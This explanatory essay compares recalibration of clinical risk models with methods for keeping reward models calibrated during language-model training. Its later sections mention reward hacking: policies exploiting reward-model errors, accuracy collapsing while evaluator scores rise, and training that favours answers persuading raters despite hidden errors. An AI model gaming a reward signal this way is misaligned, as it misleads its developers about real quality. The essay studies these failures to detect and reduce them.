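A hospital can repair a risk model once it knows what happened to its patients. Statisticians estimate the calibration intercept a and slope b from the recorded outcomes, then replace each patient's old log-odds with a + b × the old log-odds. The simplest repair, which *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* calls recalibration in the large, keeps b at 1 and changes only a so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. Logistic recalibration also estimates b, which scales the effect of every predictor by the same factor. For a malnutrition model used in New York hospitals, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* found that logistic recalibration generally worked better than changing the intercept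 alone. If neither is enough, statisticians can re-estimate the weights of individual predictors or build a new model, which takes more data.

A model for Kawasaki disease shows the effect of a change of intercept. The disease inflames blood vessels, mostly in children under five, and can cause aneurysms in the arteries of the heart. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used data from a hospital in Suzhou, where 2.4% of patients had a medium or giant aneurysm. They tested the model on 443 patients in Fuzhou, of whom 9.7% had one.

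| Result in Fuzhou | Original model | After changing the intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Observed cases as a share of predicted cases | 21% | 100% |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| c-statistic | 0.689 | 0.689 |

The new intercept corrected the level of risk but changed little else, and predictions above 20% were still too high. The numbers of observed and predicted cases had to match perfectly because the researchers fitted the intercept to the same patients.

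The original model predicted five times too many aneurysms in Fuzhou, most likely because of how it was trained. The researchers had oversampled the rare aneurysm cases until they made up 49% of the training data, and the model's average prediction in Fuzhou was about 46%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the difference in incidence, but that can't be the main cause. Aneurysms were four times as common in Fuzhou as in Suzhou, so a model with the right intercept for Suzhou should have predicted too few cases in Fuzhou. By a rough calculation, its average prediction there would have been about 3%, a third of the true rate.

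Adjusting the intercept a and a positive slope b cannot correct a wrong order, because the patient with the higher old risk still gets the higher new risk. If the old model ranks a patient in shock above one with kidney failure, but a new treatment has made shock the less dangerous condition, no choice of a and positive b will move the patient with kidney failure ahead. A negative b would, but it would also reverse every pair that was ranked correctly.

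### Why the cause of the drift matters

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to adjusting a model before anyone knows why it is wrong. In their hypothetical example, a model built at Hospital A predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated, because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently, and adjusts it. If Hospital B's method is unusual, the adjusted model is worse for most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the adjusted model will soon be wrong at Hospital B too.

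They also describe a real model that underestimated the risk of prostate cancer in later patients. Doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples instead of six, and pathologists had begun classifying more tumours as high-grade. A doctor who knows about these changes can judge whether the old model suits a given clinic, but could not tell this from an intercept fitted at one hospital.

Finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may not have. Swaminathan and colleagues accept this and support recalibration once someone has looked into the cause. In the Kawasaki example, correcting for the oversampling is clearly right everywhere. But the researchers could not explain why aneurysms were so much more common in Fuzhou, so it is unclear which other hospitals should use the Fuzhou intercept.

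### Adjusting the spread of reward scores

Reward models have no recorded outcomes of this kind, so developers need substitutes. Each substitute repairs only some of the three properties of the scores.

| Method | New labels needed | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Comparisons | Spread, by one factor for all pairs |
| Retraining on the current policy's responses | Comparisons of those responses | Order and spread |
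| Retraining on the reward model's own labels | None from raters | Order, if most of its own labels are right |
| Calibrating on checkable answers | Reference answers | Level and spread on similar tasks |
| A common rubric | Yes-or-no answers about each response | Level and spread across prompts |
| Probabilities over quality grades | Grades for some responses | Mainly level |
| Ensembles | None | Order, where the members make different mistakes |

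Temperature scaling corresponds to correcting the slope. Developers divide every score gap by one positive number T, chosen to fit new comparisons. If a gap of 2.2 implies 90% agreement but raters agree on only 75% of such pairs, T = 2 reduces the gap to 1.1 and the prediction to 75%. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted one T for each reward model on 11,026 pairs and tested the result on 11,535 pairs with different prompts.

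*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured how much temperature scaling helps language models that moderate content. The general-purpose models were all overconfident, and the best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Using a single T for each model reduced its ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. However, scaling did not help find the mistakes, because the same decisions remain the least confident. When a person reviewed those decisions, the error rate among the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for one model but was still 24.7% for another, with or without scaling.

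A single T also fails if the scores are too far apart on some prompts and too close together on others, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out for models that choose between several options. Suppose the two scores in every pair differ by 1.1, which implies 75% agreement. Half the pairs are about cooking, where raters agree with the reward model 90% of the time, and half are about law, where they agree 60% of the time. Overall agreement is 75%, so the best T is 1 and the ECE is zero, although the model is wrong by 15 points on both subjects. A separate T for each subject would fix this, but each would need its own labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* adds that any such correction goes out of date as training changes the policy's responses.

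### New comparisons from the current policy

Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can also repair its rankings. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which the current policy writes two responses to a new prompt, a rater picks the better one, and developers add the pair to all the earlier comparisons. They then refit the reward model, train the policy on the new scores, and start again.

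The responses that raters compare must come from the current policy because the reward model's errors are otherwise too rare to find. In Gans's three-response example, the reward model's serious mistake is to score the bad response C above the good response A. The reference policy writes C 2% of the time, so only about 2 in 100 pairs of its responses contain one A and one C. After training at τ = 0.01, about 35 in 100 do, and raters would quickly expose the mistake. But by then the policy almost never writes B, so new comparisons provide little information about it. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data preserves what the reward model learned about B's rank.

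Detecting a large fall in accuracy takes fewer labels than repairing it. With 400 random comparisons, the 95% margin of error for accuracy is at most about five percentage points. Repair is more expensive because the policy keeps changing, which requires new comparisons. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, name this cost as a main obstacle to better reward models. An AI judge can replace human raters, but the reward model then depends on how good the judge is.

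### Reward models that label their own training data

Wang and colleagues avoid new labels by training the reward model on its own scores. Their method, SAVE, estimates the current policy's average score on each prompt. It treats responses that score well above this average as good and those well below as bad, drops the unclear ones, and trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%.

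R2M, the method described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), also gives the reward model new information. It feeds in the policy's internal states, the numbers that the policy's network computes as it processes a response. The researchers found that responses with similar internal states tended to have similar reward scores and preference labels. After each training step, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a preferred and a rejected response. It updates only the final scoring layer and the part that reads the internal states, which limits the extra computation. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

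They tested R2M with RLOO, a training algorithm that, like GRPO, compares scores within a group of responses. The win rates here are for a policy built on Llama 3 8B, measured on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, and are corrected for response length.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of internal states | 25.4% |
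| R2M | 34.5% |

The original reward model was right on 72.3% of held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback. After training, R2M was right on 77.4% or 78.6% of them, depending on the policy. The result with random noise suggests that the internal states contain useful information.

This is evidence that a reward model's ranking can improve without new human labels. But the UltraFeedback pairs are not responses from the trained policy, so the accuracy figures do not show whether R2M repaired the ranking of that policy's responses, where optimisation is most likely to damage it. If a bad response like C has the highest score, R2M labels it as preferred and raises its score further. Huang and colleagues also did not test whether the wider gaps match how often raters agree.

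### Giving the scores a fixed level

For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, developers can compare scores with whether each answer is correct, which is close to a clinical outcome. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows how arbitrary the usual scores are. A reward model's raw scores, when put through the logistic function, implied that 90% of a set of answers were correct, but only 47% were.

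FuturixAI, the company that wrote the paper, trained policies with its own AI judge, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct without using the answer key. The researchers had fitted an intercept and slope to the judge's probabilities on 1,024 answers from other language models, and then left that intercept and slope unchanged. They used the answer key only to audit the judge on the policies' answers.

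In one run, the policy trained only on problems that the starting model mostly failed. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one in 89% of pairs. The average probability was 28%, but only 17% of answers were right, compared with 36% in the data used to fit the intercept. As in many clinical models, the ranking remained good while the probabilities were too high, at least partly because the outcome had become rarer. The researchers recommend refitting on about 100 labelled hard answers. In another test, 100 labels lowered the expected calibration error for Python programs from 0.142 to 0.090.

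An audit of this kind can detect failures only on the tasks it includes. The worst best-of-N failures in PPE were all in Python programming, so a check on mathematics alone would have missed them.

Rubrics can extend a common scale to tasks without an answer key. Schmidt and colleagues did this for search results with a method from educational testing, which places students who sat different exams on one scale if the exams share some questions. Here the documents are the students and the five yes-or-no questions are the shared items. The chance that a document passes question c is

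σ(γ × (t × s + a − β)),

where s is its original Bradley–Terry score. The numbers β and γ describe how hard question c is and how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones, and they are the same for every query. The offset a and the positive factor t belong to one query and set the level and spread of its scores. A document whose adjusted score, t × s + a, equals β passes the question half the time, whatever the query.

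Schmidt and colleagues checked the result against 7,080 grades from 46 people who saw neither the scores nor the older labels. The ECE against these grades was 0.054. A useful document had a higher adjusted score than a useless one in 91% of pairs, including pairs from different queries. Because t is positive, the method cannot repair a wrong order within a query. They suggest using such scores as rewards but tested them only for search.

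Another approach builds a fixed scale into the reward model. The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* outputs a probability for each grade from 1 to 9 instead of a single number. Its score is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities, and the chance that response A beats response B is the chance that A's grade is higher. The researchers labelled training responses as good, normal or bad, and trained the model to grade good ones 7–9, normal ones 4–6 and bad ones 1–3. After this training, the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model clearly separated 100 responses that experts had chosen as good from 100 that they had chosen as bad.

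The labels helped less with ranking. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 67.3% on tasks with checkable answers but fell from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, which came from an AI system with simple manual correction. They did not test whether a grade of 7 still means the same thing when prompts or policies change, so developers would still need new grades to check for drift.

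### Ensembles and shared mistakes

Averaging several reward models can improve the ranking without new labels if their mistakes differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with n unbiased models, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of models halves the upper bound on the shortfall.

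This fails when ensemble members make the same mistakes, which is likely if developers build them from the same language model or train them on similar data. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members leaves 77% of a single member's typical error, and adding more members can't reduce it below 71%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when the members differed before reward training, but could not remove shared errors.

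*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several AI evaluators. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose, then fell while the evaluators' combined score kept rising. Accuracy had also collapsed late in training with a single evaluator.

### What monitoring can show without labels

A rising average score can come from real improvement or from exploitation of the reward model's mistakes. The average is even less informative if the reward model is itself changing. Huang and colleagues take it as a good sign that scores were higher with R2M than with the frozen reward model, but scores from two different reward models have no common zero point.

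Longer responses are also an ambiguous sign of exploitation. They may raise suspicion because reward models often favour long answers, but a policy can also write more because it has learned to reason at greater length. That probably happened in the main experiment of *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where the average response grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens (words or parts of words) when the AI judge supplied the reward and to 1,049 when the answer key supplied it.

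A reward model can start ranking responses wrongly while the distribution of its scores stays the same. Suppose it gives four responses the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, in order of quality. After the prompts change, it gives four new responses the same scores, but in reverse order of quality. The histogram is unchanged, but pairwise accuracy has fallen from 100% to zero. False alarms are also possible, since a harmless offset in the scores changes the histogram and would set off the energy detector that LeVine and colleagues tested.

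Some checks that need no labels do test how a reward model ranks responses. If paraphrasing two responses reverses which one scores higher, at least one of the two rankings is wrong. If the members of an ensemble rank two responses differently, some of them are wrong. But a reward model can be consistently wrong, and ensemble members can agree on a mistake, so passing these checks proves little. Developers can best use them to choose which responses to send to raters.

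### When raters change or make mistakes

New labels can differ from old ones because the responses have changed or because the raters have. To tell these apart, developers can ask the new raters to judge a sample of the original pairs. If the new raters mostly repeat the old choices, a drop in accuracy on new pairs must have another cause. If they choose differently, developers face Hospital B's question of whose standards the model should follow. Developers who retrain on the new labels adopt the standards of the new raters, who may be less typical of users than the old ones.

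Human standards can differ a lot. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, older labels had marked a set of documents as relevant, and annotators judged 37.5% of them not useful. The sample overstates ordinary disagreement because it consisted mostly of cases where the old labels and the new method favoured different search systems. Even so, neither set of labels records a fixed outcome, such as a death in hospital.

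Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. If 70% of them prefer a confident answer with a hidden error to a correct but hesitant one, a reward model trained on enough new comparisons learns to score the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Its pairwise calibration and its agreement with the majority are then perfect, but best-of-N picks the wrong answer every time. More labels from the same raters only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. Training the policy against this reward model would favour whatever persuades raters, including errors they do not notice.

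Developers can measure this problem on tasks with checkable answers by hiding the answer key from raters and counting how often they prefer a wrong answer. Essays and personal advice have no answer key. More time, sources or expert help may improve raters' judgment on these tasks, but developers have no independent record of quality to compare it with.
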